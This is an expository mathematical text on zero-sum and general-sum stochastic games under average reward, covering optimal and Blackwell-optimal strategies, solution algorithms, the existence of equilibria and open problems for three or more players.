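In state 1 of the rest game, the payoff is 2 for T against L, 1 for B against R, and 0 for the other two pairs. T against L is followed by a stage in state 2, where the payoff is 0. Because the game is unichain but not irreducible, Gillette's result doesn't cover it.

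The equation for state 2 is g + h(2) = h(1). The advantage of starting in state 1 is therefore exactly g, the average payoff from one stage. Substituting this into the equation for state 1 and subtracting h(1) gives

g = val of the matrix with rows (2−g, 0) and (0, 1).

By the formula for 2×2 games, g = (2−g)/(3−g), or g² − 4g + 2 = 0. One root is above 2, the largest payoff in the game, so the value is

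g = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

Player 1 plays T with probability 1/(3−g) = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, and player 2 plays L with the same probability. These numbers are the limits of the discounted values and strategies we found earlier.

We can check the result without the equation. Suppose player 1 plays T with probability x on every visit to state 1. If player 2 always plays R, the game stays in state 1 and player 1 averages 1−x. If player 2 always plays L, each visit to state 1 earns 2x on average and takes 1+x stages on average, including the rest, so player 1 averages 2x/(1+x). At x = √2 − 1, both averages equal 2 − √2.

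The strategy also guarantees player 1 an expected average of at least 0.586 in every finite game that starts in state 1. State 1 has the larger bias, so the h terms in the sum above can only raise player 1's expected payoff. If play starts in state 2, player 1's expected total is at most 0.586 lower than this average would give.

### No single strategy is exactly optimal for all small λ

When two players move simultaneously, even a unichain game need not have a Blackwell-optimal strategy, one that is optimal for every sufficiently small λ. In the rest game, player 1's optimal strategy is unique for each λ, and the probability it assigns to T rises as λ falls. So no stationary strategy is optimal for two different values of λ.

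However, the loss from using the average-optimal strategy is small. Discounting the inequality E[r_t + h(s_(t+1))] ≥ g + h(s_t) before summing over t shows that this strategy guarantees at least g − λD in the discounted game. The discounted value is at most g + λD by the same argument for player 2, so player 1 loses at most 2λD. In the rest game starting from state 1, the actual loss is about 0.086λ, or 0.0009 at λ = 0.01.

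Grand-Clément and Vieille call a strategy Blackwell ε-optimal if, for every sufficiently small λ, it guarantees the discounted value to within ε against any stationary opponent. In a unichain game, an average-optimal stationary strategy from the equation is Blackwell ε-optimal for every ε > 0, and its guarantee holds even if the opponent isn't stationary. In Grand-Clément and Vieille's modified Big Match, not even a Markov strategy is Blackwell ε-optimal when ε is small.

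The bias criterion requires a stationary strategy's loss to be much smaller than λ. Among strategies with the same average reward, it compares the next term of the discounted payoff, which is proportional to λ. Matthew Sobel claimed in 1971 that unichain games always have a stationary equilibrium under this criterion. In 1975, Federgruen and colleagues found an error in the proof but left the question open. Federgruen disproved the claim in 1977 with a game much like the rest game. State 2 again has reward 0 and leads back to state 1, where the players face the following choices.

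| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, then go to state 2 | 1, then stay in state 1 |
| **B** | −1, then stay in state 1 | 3, then go to state 2 |

Player 1 can guarantee an average of 1 by always playing T, and no other stationary strategy guarantees as much. Every reply to T gives the same average, but player 2 does slightly better under discounting by always playing R. The discounted payoff is exactly 1 under R, while any use of L raises it by an amount proportional to λ. But if player 2 always plays R, player 1 can switch to B and average 3/2. To prevent this, player 2 has to play L at least a third of the time, which isn't a best reply to T under the bias criterion, so no stationary pair is an equilibrium.

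In the discounted version, player 1 plays B with probability about λ/4, which raises player 1's guarantee from 1 to the game's value of about 1 + λ/4. No fixed probability is optimal for every λ.

Games with perfect information have Blackwell-optimal strategies, even without the unichain condition. Gaubert and colleagues point out that we can find them by solving a single discounted game, if λ is below the game's threshold. The rest game has no such threshold.

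Grand-Clément and Vieille relate these results to robust Markov decision processes, in which a player doesn't know the transition probabilities and prepares for the worst case. If the worst case can differ for each state and action, the problem corresponds to a perfect-information game against nature. They cite a result that such unichain problems have a Blackwell-optimal strategy if the average-optimal strategy is unique. This result does not extend to simultaneous moves, because the rest game has a unique average-optimal strategy but no Blackwell-optimal one.

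### The Big Match with return

Suppose we change the Big Match so that play in either of its two absorbing states returns to the open state with probability η > 0 after each stage and otherwise stays where it is. The game is then unichain, so both players have optimal stationary strategies.

Set h = 0 in the open state. In the state that pays 1, the average-reward equation becomes g + h = 1 + (1−η)h, so its bias is (1−g)/η. Similarly, the bias of the state that pays 0 is −g/η. The matrix for the open state is

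| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 + (1−g)/η | −g/η |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |

and its value must be g. We guess g = 1/2, as in the original game. The columns then give player 1 the same payoff if T has probability

q = η/(1+2η),

and that payoff is 1/2. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, both rows also give 1/2, which confirms the guess. At η = 0.1, player 1 plays T with probability 0.1/1.2 ≈ 0.083.

At this probability, player 1 plays B an average of 1 + 1/η times before playing T. The result of T lasts 1 + 1/η stages on average, counting the stage in which player 1 plays T. So if player 2 always plays L, player 1 gets 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The two halves swap if player 2 always plays R.

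| η | Probability of T | Average number of B's before T | Bias of the state that pays 1 | Stages that ensure an average of at least 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 11 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 101 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1,001 | 500 | 50,000 |

The last column follows from the earlier bound on the total payoff. Starting from the open state, player 1's expected total over n stages is at least n/2 − 1/(2η).

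As η falls to 0, the value of the open state stays at 1/2, but player 1's optimal strategies converge to "always B", which guarantees only 0. The biases grow without bound, so the average-reward equation has no solution in the limit. The other two states both have value 1/2 for every positive η, because play eventually returns to the open state, but their values jump to 1 and 0 at η = 0.

When η is small, player 1 also needs to know it accurately. Suppose player 1 believes η is 0.01 when it is 0.001. Player 1 then plays B about 101 times before each T, but the result of T lasts about 1,001 stages. Player 2 can hold the average to 101/1,102, or about 0.09, by always playing R. The theorem guarantees an optimal stationary strategy for each game, but not a single strategy that works well for all nearby games.

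### Computing the value and the strategies

The value of the rest game is irrational, so in general repeated arithmetic can only approximate the solution. Hoffman and Karp's 1966 algorithm alternates between solving matrix games and solving a one-player problem. We start with a guess for h and fix one player's strategy to the optimal mixed strategies of the resulting matrix games. We then find the opponent's best reply by solving a Markov decision process, which gives new values of g and h for the next round.

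If player 1 commits in the rest game and we start with h = 0, player 1 first plays T with probability 1/3. Player 2's best reply is L, which gives g = 1/2. The next four rounds give g = 4/7, 7/12, 24/41 and 41/70, the last of which is within 0.0001 of 2 − √2. In each round, player 1's current strategy guarantees an average reward of g.

The algorithm converges here, although Hoffman and Karp's proof covers only irreducible games. Federgruen points out in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games* (1980) that each round also requires solving a system with at least as many equations as states.

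For unichain games, Federgruen instead uses value iteration, which only requires solving one matrix game per state in each round. We replace h(s) with val[r(s,a,b) + Σ p(s'|s,a,b)h(s')], then subtract the same number from every state's result to keep the results from growing. Before the subtraction, the smallest change in any state is a lower bound on g and the largest is an upper bound. These bounds follow from the argument for the average-reward equation. If h(s) rises by at least m in every state, player 1's current mixed actions guarantee an average reward of at least m. We can stop once the bounds are close enough.

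Simple value iteration may fail if play is periodic. Suppose play alternates between two states whatever the players do, with payoffs of 1 and 0. Starting from h = 0, the changes are 1 and 0 in the first round, 0 and 1 in the second, and so on. The bounds stay at 0 and 1, although the average reward is 1/2. Federgruen avoids this by adding some probability of staying put in every state. This doesn't change the long-run share of time spent in each state under any pair of stationary strategies, so the average rewards and optimal strategies stay the same.

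Akian and Naepels analyse relative Krasnoselskii–Mann iteration, in which the new list of numbers is θ times the old one plus 1−θ times the result of value iteration. Apart from a rescaling of the payoffs, this is Federgruen's method with an extra probability θ of staying in the current state. For the rest game with θ = 1/2, starting from h = 0, it gives the following bounds.

| Round | Lower bound on g | Upper bound on g | Probability of T |
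|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.603 | 0.397 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.567 | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| 6 | 0.578 | 0.587 | 0.413 |

The gap between the bounds shrinks by more than half in every round. Federgruen had already proved that it shrinks geometrically in unichain games but gave no explicit rate. Akian and Naepels derive one. Let p be the smallest positive probability of moving from one state to a different one under any pair of actions, and let θ = p/(1+p). With this choice, every possible transition, including staying in the same state, has probability at least θ.

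In a unichain game, there is a number k, no larger than the number of states, such that play from any two starting states can reach a common state after k rounds, whichever pure strategies the players use. The two distributions over states after k rounds therefore overlap by at least θ^k, so k rounds shrink differences between states to at most 1 − θ^k of their original size. In the rest game, p = 1 and k = 1, so each round at least halves the differences. In the Big Match with return, p = η and k = 1. Reducing the differences a hundredfold takes at most 49 rounds when η = 0.1, but may take about 4,600 when η = 0.001.

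The number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows only like log(1/ε). Earlier bounds for simultaneous-move games grew like 1/ε or faster, although the best of these holds under a milder condition than unichain. When the error shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000001, a bound proportional to 1/ε grows a thousandfold, while one proportional to log(1/ε) only doubles. But the new bound also contains the factor kθ^(−k), which can be enormous. With p = 0.01 and k = 10, θ^(−k) alone is about 10²⁰.

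The iteration takes on the order of M^k rounds to find exactly optimal pure strategies if the players move in turn, the payoffs are integers, and the transition probabilities are fractions with common denominator M.

Federgruen's 1980 paper gives another method for games that aren't unichain but have optimal stationary strategies and the same value from every state. The method applies a small amount of discounting in each round and reduces it over time. If the interest rate in round n is 1/n and the discounted values have no fractional powers of λ, the error shrinks like (ln n)/n, which is much slower than a geometric rate.

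More recent algorithms deal with other classes of games. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses Blackwell-optimal strategies to move from discounted to average reward in games without chance moves. *Algorithms for zero-sum stochastic games with the risk-sensitive average criterion* (2025) approximates the value between a rising lower bound and a falling upper bound when players also care about risk.

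## Equilibria in games that are not zero-sum

When the players' payoffs don't sum to zero, the proof that an equilibrium exists has to start from best replies, because there is no single number that one player tries to raise and the other tries to lower. In 1964, A. M. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi each proved that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Like Shapley's theorem, this result holds regardless of which states can lead to which others. Under average reward, the unichain condition again guarantees a stationary equilibrium, but the proof is harder.

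### A fixed point of best replies

Let the profile x give each player's action probabilities in every state. If all players except player i follow x, player i faces a Markov decision process and has a stationary strategy that is a best reply from every starting state. Let B(x) be the set of profiles in which every player uses such a best reply to the others' strategies in x. A stationary equilibrium is a profile x that belongs to B(x).

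Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists if B satisfies three conditions. Rogers checks them for the discounted game.

- B(x) is never empty. This follows from the one-player theory.
- B(x) is convex, meaning that if it contains two profiles, it also contains every weighted average of them. To see this, let w(s) be the most that player i can get from state s. A stationary reply is best from every state exactly when, in each state, it uses only actions that attain the maximum in the equation for w(s). The player can mix these actions in any proportions, so averaging two best replies gives another one.
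- B has a closed graph. If profiles x_n converge to x, and best replies to them converge to some y, then y is a best reply to x. This holds because discounted payoffs are continuous in the action probabilities, so the inequalities that make a reply best still hold in the limit.

### What zero-sum games have in addition

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no way to compute it, and there may be several. A discounted game with one state has the same stationary equilibria as the one-round game played in that state, so the two friends who want to meet still have to coordinate on one of several equilibria.

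The contraction property also fails. In an example with two states, player 1 alone chooses in state 1 and player 2 alone chooses in state 2. Each can keep play in the current state or send it to the other.

| Choice | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 sends in state 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
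| Player 2 sends in state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let λ = 1/4. Starting from state 1, player 1 gets 1 by always keeping. Sending gives player 1 9/4 if player 2 always keeps, but always sending gives 0 if player 2 always sends. Starting from state 2, player 2 gets 1 by always keeping. Always sending gives player 2 9/7 if player 1 always sends, and 0 if player 1 always keeps. Player 1 therefore wants to do the opposite of player 2, while player 2 wants to do the same as player 1, so no pure stationary pair is an equilibrium.

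In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. State 2 is then worth 4/3 to player 1, so sending from state 1 is worth (3/4)(4/3) = 1, the same as keeping.

Player 2 is also indifferent, but in state 2 player 1 gets 7/4 if player 2 keeps and 3/4 if player 2 sends. A tiny change in player 2's continuation payoffs can change that choice, and player 1's payoff then changes by 1. The map from continuation payoffs to current payoffs is therefore discontinuous, so it cannot be a contraction.

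Value iteration fails in this game. Starting from zero, the players' best choices in successive rounds are (keep, keep), (send, keep), (send, send), (keep, send), and then (keep, keep) again. The choices never settle on one pair, because the computed payoffs would then converge to that pair's payoffs and the pair would be an equilibrium, but no such pair is an equilibrium here. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) show in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* that the variants of value iteration known at the time cannot find stationary equilibria in some general-sum games. In some of these games, value iteration instead finds an equilibrium in which the players cycle through several strategies.

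### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

In *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2025) prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player discounted game with perfect information is in PPAD, as is approximating the value of a discounted zero-sum game. Others had already proved that finding such an equilibrium is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, so it can't be done in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD can. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the same hardness result holds for finding an approximate equilibrium, in which each player could gain up to 0.0005 by deviating.

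Their result also implies that a two-player game of this kind has an equilibrium with rational probabilities if its payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor are rational. They construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Finding an exact stationary equilibrium in four-player games is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

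A third player matters because each player's mixed action then affects the payoffs of two others at once. In a two-player game, suppose player 2 chooses in some state and has several equally good actions, which may be worth different amounts to player 1. By mixing the best and the worst of them for player 1, player 2 can give player 1 any amount in between. An algorithm can therefore look for the players' payoffs first and work out the probabilities afterwards. With three players, a single mix may be unable to give both of the other players the required amounts, even if each amount is possible separately.

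Hansen and Nie cite results showing that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is also in PPAD for games with simultaneous moves and any number of players. Exact equilibria can be irrational even with two players, as in the rest game.

### Best replies that are not convex

Rogers proved in 1969 that every unichain game with a finite number of players has a stationary equilibrium for average reward. Sobel proved nearly the same results in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games* (1971) and learned of Rogers's work shortly after finishing the paper.

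In a unichain game, the average reward is continuous, so the best-reply correspondence still has a closed graph. If the game is irreducible, the sets of best replies are also convex, and the proof for discounted games works with few changes. Rogers found that convexity can fail when there are transient states. He didn't write out an example, but a game with one player and two states is enough to show this.

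In state 1, the player can stay or go to state 2, and gets 1 in either case. In state 2, the player can choose a good action that pays 1 or a bad action that pays 0, and play then returns to state 1. This process is unichain because state 2 always leads back to state 1. If the player goes with probability u and chooses the bad action with probability z, the average reward is

1 − uz/(1+u).

The maximum is 1, and the player attains it exactly when u = 0 or z = 0. Two optimal strategies are therefore to never go to state 2, even with a plan to always choose the bad action there, and to always go and always choose the good action. Halfway between these strategies, at u = z = 1/2, the average is only 5/6.

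Under discounting, always choosing the bad action in state 2 isn't a best reply, because it gives a lower reward when play starts there. A single bad payoff at the start doesn't affect the average reward from state 2, so under average reward the best replies also include strategies that choose bad actions in states visited at most once.

Rogers first considered a fixed-point theorem that replaces convexity with a weaker topological condition, but it wasn't clear how to prove that best replies satisfy it, so he instead applied Kakutani's theorem to a convex part of the best-reply set. A best reply belongs to this part if no action in any state, including the transient ones, improves on it in the average-reward equation. In the example, this excludes every strategy with z > 0, because the bad action is worse than the good one by 1 in state 2. The remaining strategies, with z = 0 and any u from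 0 to 1, form a convex set.

This part of the best-reply set is always convex. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, player i's best average g is unique and the bias h is unique up to a constant, so every strategy in this part uses the same h. The part consists of exactly the strategies that, in every state s, use only actions that maximize the expected payoff plus the expected h of the next state. The player can mix these actions freely, as in the discounted game. The part is never empty because the average-reward equation has a solution, and the smaller map that keeps only this part has a closed graph because g and h are continuous in the strategies. A fixed point of this map is an equilibrium, since each player still uses a best reply.

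Rogers extended the theorem to games in which each stage lasts a random length of time and the players care about their average payoff per unit of time.

### Sobel's map and its discontinuity

Sobel used Luitzen Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to continuous functions instead of sets of best replies. Nash had used the same method to prove that one-round games have equilibria. The method is to shift each player's probabilities toward actions that would improve that player's payoff, then show that any profile this shift leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

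Sobel also wanted to compare strategies with the same average reward by their bias. His map therefore applies several tests in order and moves to the next one only when no action can improve the result of the previous one. The error that Federgruen and colleagues found is that this can make the map discontinuous. In their one-player example, states 1 and 2 are absorbing and pay 1 and 0. From state 3 the player has three actions:

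- Action 1 costs a large amount M and leads to state 1.
- Action 2 costs nothing and leads to state 1.
- Action 3 costs nothing and leads to state 2.

Suppose the player uses action 1 with probability x and action 3 otherwise. For x slightly below 1, action 2 would raise the average reward by 1−x, so the map gives action 2 only a little probability. At x = 1, no action can raise the average. The next test then applies, and because action 2 saves M compared with action 1, the map suddenly gives action 2 a large probability.

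This example isn't unichain, and Federgruen and colleagues repaired the proof for average reward in unichain games. All starting states then have the same average, so the test that compares the average rewards of the states an action can lead to is unnecessary. For a given profile x, let player i's average be g and bias h. The test that remains is how much action a would improve on x in the average-reward equation:

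b(s,a) = max{0, r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a)h(s') − g − h(s)},

where r and p are averages over the other players' actions. The map replaces each probability x(s,a) with

[x(s,a) + b(s,a)] / [1 + Σ b(s,a')],

where the sum is over all of player i's actions a' in state s. This is continuous because g and h are.

At a fixed point, b(s,a) equals x(s,a) times the sum of the b's. If the sum were positive in some state, every action the player uses there would have a positive b, so each would be better than the player's mix of them. They cannot all be better, because the mix's value is the weighted average of theirs. All the b's are therefore zero, no action is an improvement in any state, and x is an equilibrium.

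### Equilibria as limits, and pure equilibria

Federgruen and colleagues also gave their own proof, in which the only fixed-point theorem is the one used for discounted games. They take a limit of discounted equilibria as λ falls to 0, as in the zero-sum proof, but with one inequality per player. The argument does not require convexity, and similar arguments work under their conditions B.1 (a constant number of recurrent classes) and B.2 (each player can reach every state).

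We can take such a limit in the keep-or-send game after a small change. In the original game, each state is a recurrent class when both players always keep. Suppose instead that play moves to the other state with probability 0.1 after "keep". Each state then leads to the other under every pair of strategies, so the game is irreducible. When each player either always keeps or always sends, the average rewards are as follows, with player 1's first.

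| | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 2, 0.5 | 0.91, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2.73, 1.18 | 0, 1.5 |

In each of these four pairs, one player gains by switching, so there is no pure stationary equilibrium. The mixed equilibria of the discounted games converge as λ falls.

| λ | Player 1 sends with probability | Player 2 sends with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.673 | 0.414 |
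| 0.01 | 0.617 | 0.442 |
| Average reward | 11/18 ≈ 0.611 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |

In the limit, both players average 10/9.

The game above is irreducible and has perfect information, but it has no pure stationary equilibrium for average reward. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim, which some have made, that unichain games with perfect information have such equilibria even if they aren't zero-sum. Zero-sum games with perfect information do have pure optimal strategies, but Federgruen and colleagues had already pointed out in 1975, using a two-state example, that this result doesn't extend to general-sum games.

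### Two players without the unichain condition

Since the Big Match has no exact equilibrium under average reward, in general we can hope only for an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In general-sum games, even the limit of the discounted equilibrium payoffs can fail to be an equilibrium payoff under average reward. Sorin studied the following variant of the Big Match in the 1980s. Each entry gives player 1's payoff first.

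| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 now and at every later stage | 0, 2 now and at every later stage |
| **B** | 0, 1, and the players choose again | 1, 0, and the players choose again |

For every λ, the game has a stationary equilibrium in which player 1 plays T with probability λ/(2+λ) and player 2 plays each of two actions with probability 1/2. The payoffs are 1/2 to player 1 and 2/3 to player 2.

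Under average reward, no equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2 and player 2 a payoff of 2/3. Player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 with the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, and player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by always playing L with probability 2/3. The two payoffs sum to 1 at each stage while the contest stays open, so if it never ended, at least one player would get less than they can guarantee. In an ε-equilibrium with small ε, player 1 must therefore end the contest with probability close to 1. Once it ends, the payoffs are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 2. Either way, twice player 1's payoff plus player 2's is 2, whereas payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3 would give 5/3.

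There are ε-equilibria with payoffs close to 1/2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, but they rely on a threat. At every stage, player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose between L and R, and player 1 plays T with probability one in a million. Player 1 gets 1/2 against a fair coin whatever they do, so they have no reason to deviate. Player 2 would like to play R more often, so that T is more likely to meet R. To prevent this, player 1 counts player 2's actions in blocks of 10,000 stages. If the share of L's in a block falls outside 47% to 53%, player 1 switches to a strategy that holds player 2's payoff to about 2/3 from then on. A player 2 who tosses the fair coin almost never fails this test. One who deviates enough to fail it has only about a 1% chance of meeting T before the end of the block, and one who deviates within the permitted range gains at most 0.06.

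Vieille proved that every finite two-player game has such approximate equilibria. *Two-player stochastic games I* (Vieille, 2000) reduces the problem to games in which all payoffs are zero until play reaches an absorbing state, player 2's payoff is positive once it does, and player 2 can make sure that play eventually reaches one by giving every action positive probability. *Two-player stochastic games II* (Vieille, 2000) proves the result for these games.

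In *Uniform Equilibrium*, Solan describes the general pattern of known ε-equilibria. The players stay close to some stationary profile, occasionally use other actions with small probability, and check each other with statistical tests. If a player fails a test, the others hold that player's payoff as low as they can from then on. The resulting strategy profiles are approximate equilibria in every sufficiently long finite game and in every discounted game with sufficiently small λ.

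Neyman showed in 2026 that whenever such long-run equilibria exist, some finite set of strategy profiles contains an ε-equilibrium for every weighting of the stages that never gives a later stage more weight than an earlier one. This holds even if the players use different weights. In zero-sum games the strategies can also be chosen to vary continuously with the weights, but he doesn't obtain this here, because a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. If a device sends the players private recommendations during play, mixtures of equilibria are again equilibria, and a continuous choice exists in every finite game.

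### A three-player game that needs a clock

With three players, stationary strategies can fail to form an equilibrium even when no player needs to punish anyone. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) studies a game in which each player chooses at every stage whether to continue or quit. Everyone gets 0 as long as all three continue. Once anyone quits, the payoffs stay fixed forever at values that depend on who quit at that stage.

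| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game is the same if we rename player 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. Each player does best when the player before them in this cycle quits alone.

Suppose the players quit with fixed probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ at every stage. If player 1 quits, player 1 gets 1 unless player 3 quits at the same stage, and 0 if player 3 does. So quitting is worth 1−q₃ to player 1, and similarly for the others. No choice of the three probabilities is an equilibrium:

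- If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0, and any player can get 1 by quitting.
- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and can get 1 by quitting first.
- If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 2 can get 3 by waiting for player 1, but gets less than 1 from quitting.
- If all three quit with positive probability, suppose q₃ is the largest of the three. If player 1 only waits, player 3 is at least as likely as player 2 to quit alone. A short calculation shows that waiting is then worth at least 1 to player 1, while quitting is worth only 1−q₃.

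The other cases follow by renaming the players. Solan reports that stationary strategies can't form an ε-equilibrium either when ε is small.

The discounted game does have a stationary equilibrium, in which every player quits with probability close to λ when λ is small. The three players are then equally likely to quit first, so each gets 4/3 on average once someone quits. Discounting over the wait reduces this by a quarter, to 1. A player who never quits gets 3/2 on average once one of the other two quits, but the longer wait reduces this by a third, also to 1. Under average reward, waiting does not reduce the payoff, so each player would rather never quit and get 3/2 instead of 4/3. In the limit of the discounted strategies as λ goes to 0, nobody ever quits.

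The players can solve this problem by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stage 1, player 2 does the same at stage 2 and player 3 at stage 3, and they repeat this cycle until someone quits. At other stages, each player continues. The expected payoffs g satisfy

g = ½(1,3,0) + ¼(0,1,3) + ⅛(3,0,1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1,2,1). If player 1 continues at stage 1, the game goes on with player 2 in the role player 1 just had, and the expected payoffs become (1,1,2). This gives the following comparison at stage 1.

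| | Payoff from quitting | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | ½·1 + ½·0 = ½ | ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 |
| Player 3 | ½·1 + ½·1 = 1 | ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 |

No player gains by deviating at stage 1, and by symmetry the same holds at every later stage. Deviating forever doesn't help either, because the other two players still end the game with probability 1. The strategies depend only on the stage number, so they are Markov strategies. Each turn can also be spread over several stages. For example, player 1 could quit with probability about 0.293 at each of two stages, which gives the same 1/2 probability of quitting during the turn.

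### The open problem for three or more players

Nobody knows whether every finite game with three or more players has an ε-equilibrium under average reward for every ε > 0. Neyman still called this a foundational open problem in 2026. Such equilibria do exist in games with perfect information, and Solan proved in 1999 that they exist in three-player absorbing games.

His proof again starts from discounted equilibria, but in a game with modified payoffs. If play under the limit of these equilibria eventually reaches an absorbing state, the limit gives an almost stationary equilibrium, supported by threats. If play stays in the open state and the discounted weight falls almost entirely on the payoffs there, the players can stay, again with threats. Otherwise, they can leave the open state by taking turns, as in the last example, or in some other suitable way. This approach can fail with four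 players. Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game in which no equilibrium stays close to a single stationary profile.

One method for finding equilibria in quitting games works backwards. Suppose the players know what they will get if nobody quits now. They then face a one-round game, whose equilibrium payoffs can serve as the continuation payoffs for the stage before. Repeating this gives a sequence of one-round equilibria, which the players follow in order. The construction requires someone to quit with at least a small probability at every stage, so that the game eventually ends. It works for games in which a player who quits alone gets 1 and a player who quits together with others gets at most 1.

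*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) extends this method to many absorbing games with more than two actions per player. These games pay 0 until they end and a positive amount to every player afterwards. The paper's condition concerns the action combinations that are certain to keep the game going. Two of these are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and a group of linked combinations is rectangular if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it. For example, if T against L, T against R and B against L all continue the game but B against R may end it, the group isn't rectangular. At T against L, neither player can end the game alone, but they may end it by both switching.

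They prove that an equilibrium payoff exists if no group is rectangular. This result doesn't cover the game of Flesch and colleagues, in which only one combination continues the game, because a group with a single combination is always rectangular. In a companion paper, they show that if the players can also observe a public random signal, an equilibrium payoff exists in all games with zero payoffs before the end and positive ones after it. This holds even with several non-absorbing states.

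In stopping games, players also choose when to quit, but the payoffs can vary over time and depend on random events that everyone observes. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium if the payoffs satisfy a mild bound. For more players, their proof requires the public events to contain enough randomness. A fair coin toss at every stage is enough, because the players can use blocks of past tosses as the public signal that earlier constructions had to add from outside. If the chance of heads halves at every stage, there may be only finitely many heads, and the tosses no longer provide enough randomness. It is unknown whether the result holds for four or more players without this condition. In continuous time, it can fail even with three players.

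Solan reports that every finite game has an approximate long-run equilibrium if the players can use a correlation device, which sends each of them private recommendations at every stage. The device doesn't need to observe the players' actions, and the players punish anyone who disobeys it.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

So far, the players have known the transition probabilities. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, suppose instead that the players know only a set of possible probabilities for each state and combination of actions. Each player evaluates a strategy profile by the lowest average reward it could give them.

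Even a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum when transition probabilities are uncertain and each player assumes the worst, because their worst cases differ. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and neither player has any choices. Play moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.3, and from state 1 to state 2 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Player 1's worst case is 0.4, which gives an average payoff of 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 per stage. Player 2's worst case is 0.2, which gives an average loss of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 per stage. The two worst-case payoffs sum to about −0.17, so Shapley's argument doesn't apply, even under discounting, and the problem requires the methods for general-sum games.

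Roch and Wang prove that a stationary equilibrium exists if the game is irreducible for all possible transition probabilities. In that case, the best replies are convex and Kakutani's theorem applies. They extend the result to weakly communicating games, where strategies can produce several recurrent classes. Like Rogers, they apply the fixed-point theorem to a convex part of the best replies, which they obtain from the average-reward equation. They also show that discounted equilibria approximate average-reward ones when players are patient enough.

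A sufficient condition for the extension has to restrict what each player can prevent when the others' strategies are fixed. It isn't enough that the players could get from any state to any other by acting together. Suppose we change the Big Match so that player 1 may return to the open state from the state that pays 1, and player 2 may return from the state that pays 0. Together, the players can get from any state to any other, but neither wants to leave the state they control, so the game still has no stationary equilibrium, even with known transition probabilities.

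## Games with infinitely many states or actions

In the fishing game, the stock of fish and each fleet's catch are naturally real numbers, so the theorems for finite games don't apply directly. Shapley's theorem for discounted zero-sum games extends to infinite games with few changes. Discounted general-sum games still have stationary equilibria with countably many states (ones we can number 1, 2, 3, …), but may have none with a continuum of states. Under average reward, infinitely many states and infinitely many actions cause different problems.

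### What Shapley's argument needs

The contraction in Shapley's proof doesn't depend on the number of states. If payoffs are bounded, Φ still multiplies the largest difference between two lists of continuation payoffs by at most 1−λ. But in an infinite game, it may be impossible to apply Φ at all.

With infinitely many actions, the one-stage game in a state may have no value. Suppose both players name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. Whatever mixed strategy player 1 uses, player 2 can name a number so large that player 1 almost certainly loses, and the same is true with the players reversed. Compact action sets (closed and bounded, for sets of real numbers) and continuous payoffs and transitions rule this out.

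Φ(f) must also be measurable to have an expectation over the next state. The players' optimal mixes must depend measurably on the state too, because otherwise the probabilities of later events are undefined. Measurable selection theorems guarantee that the mixes can be chosen this way.

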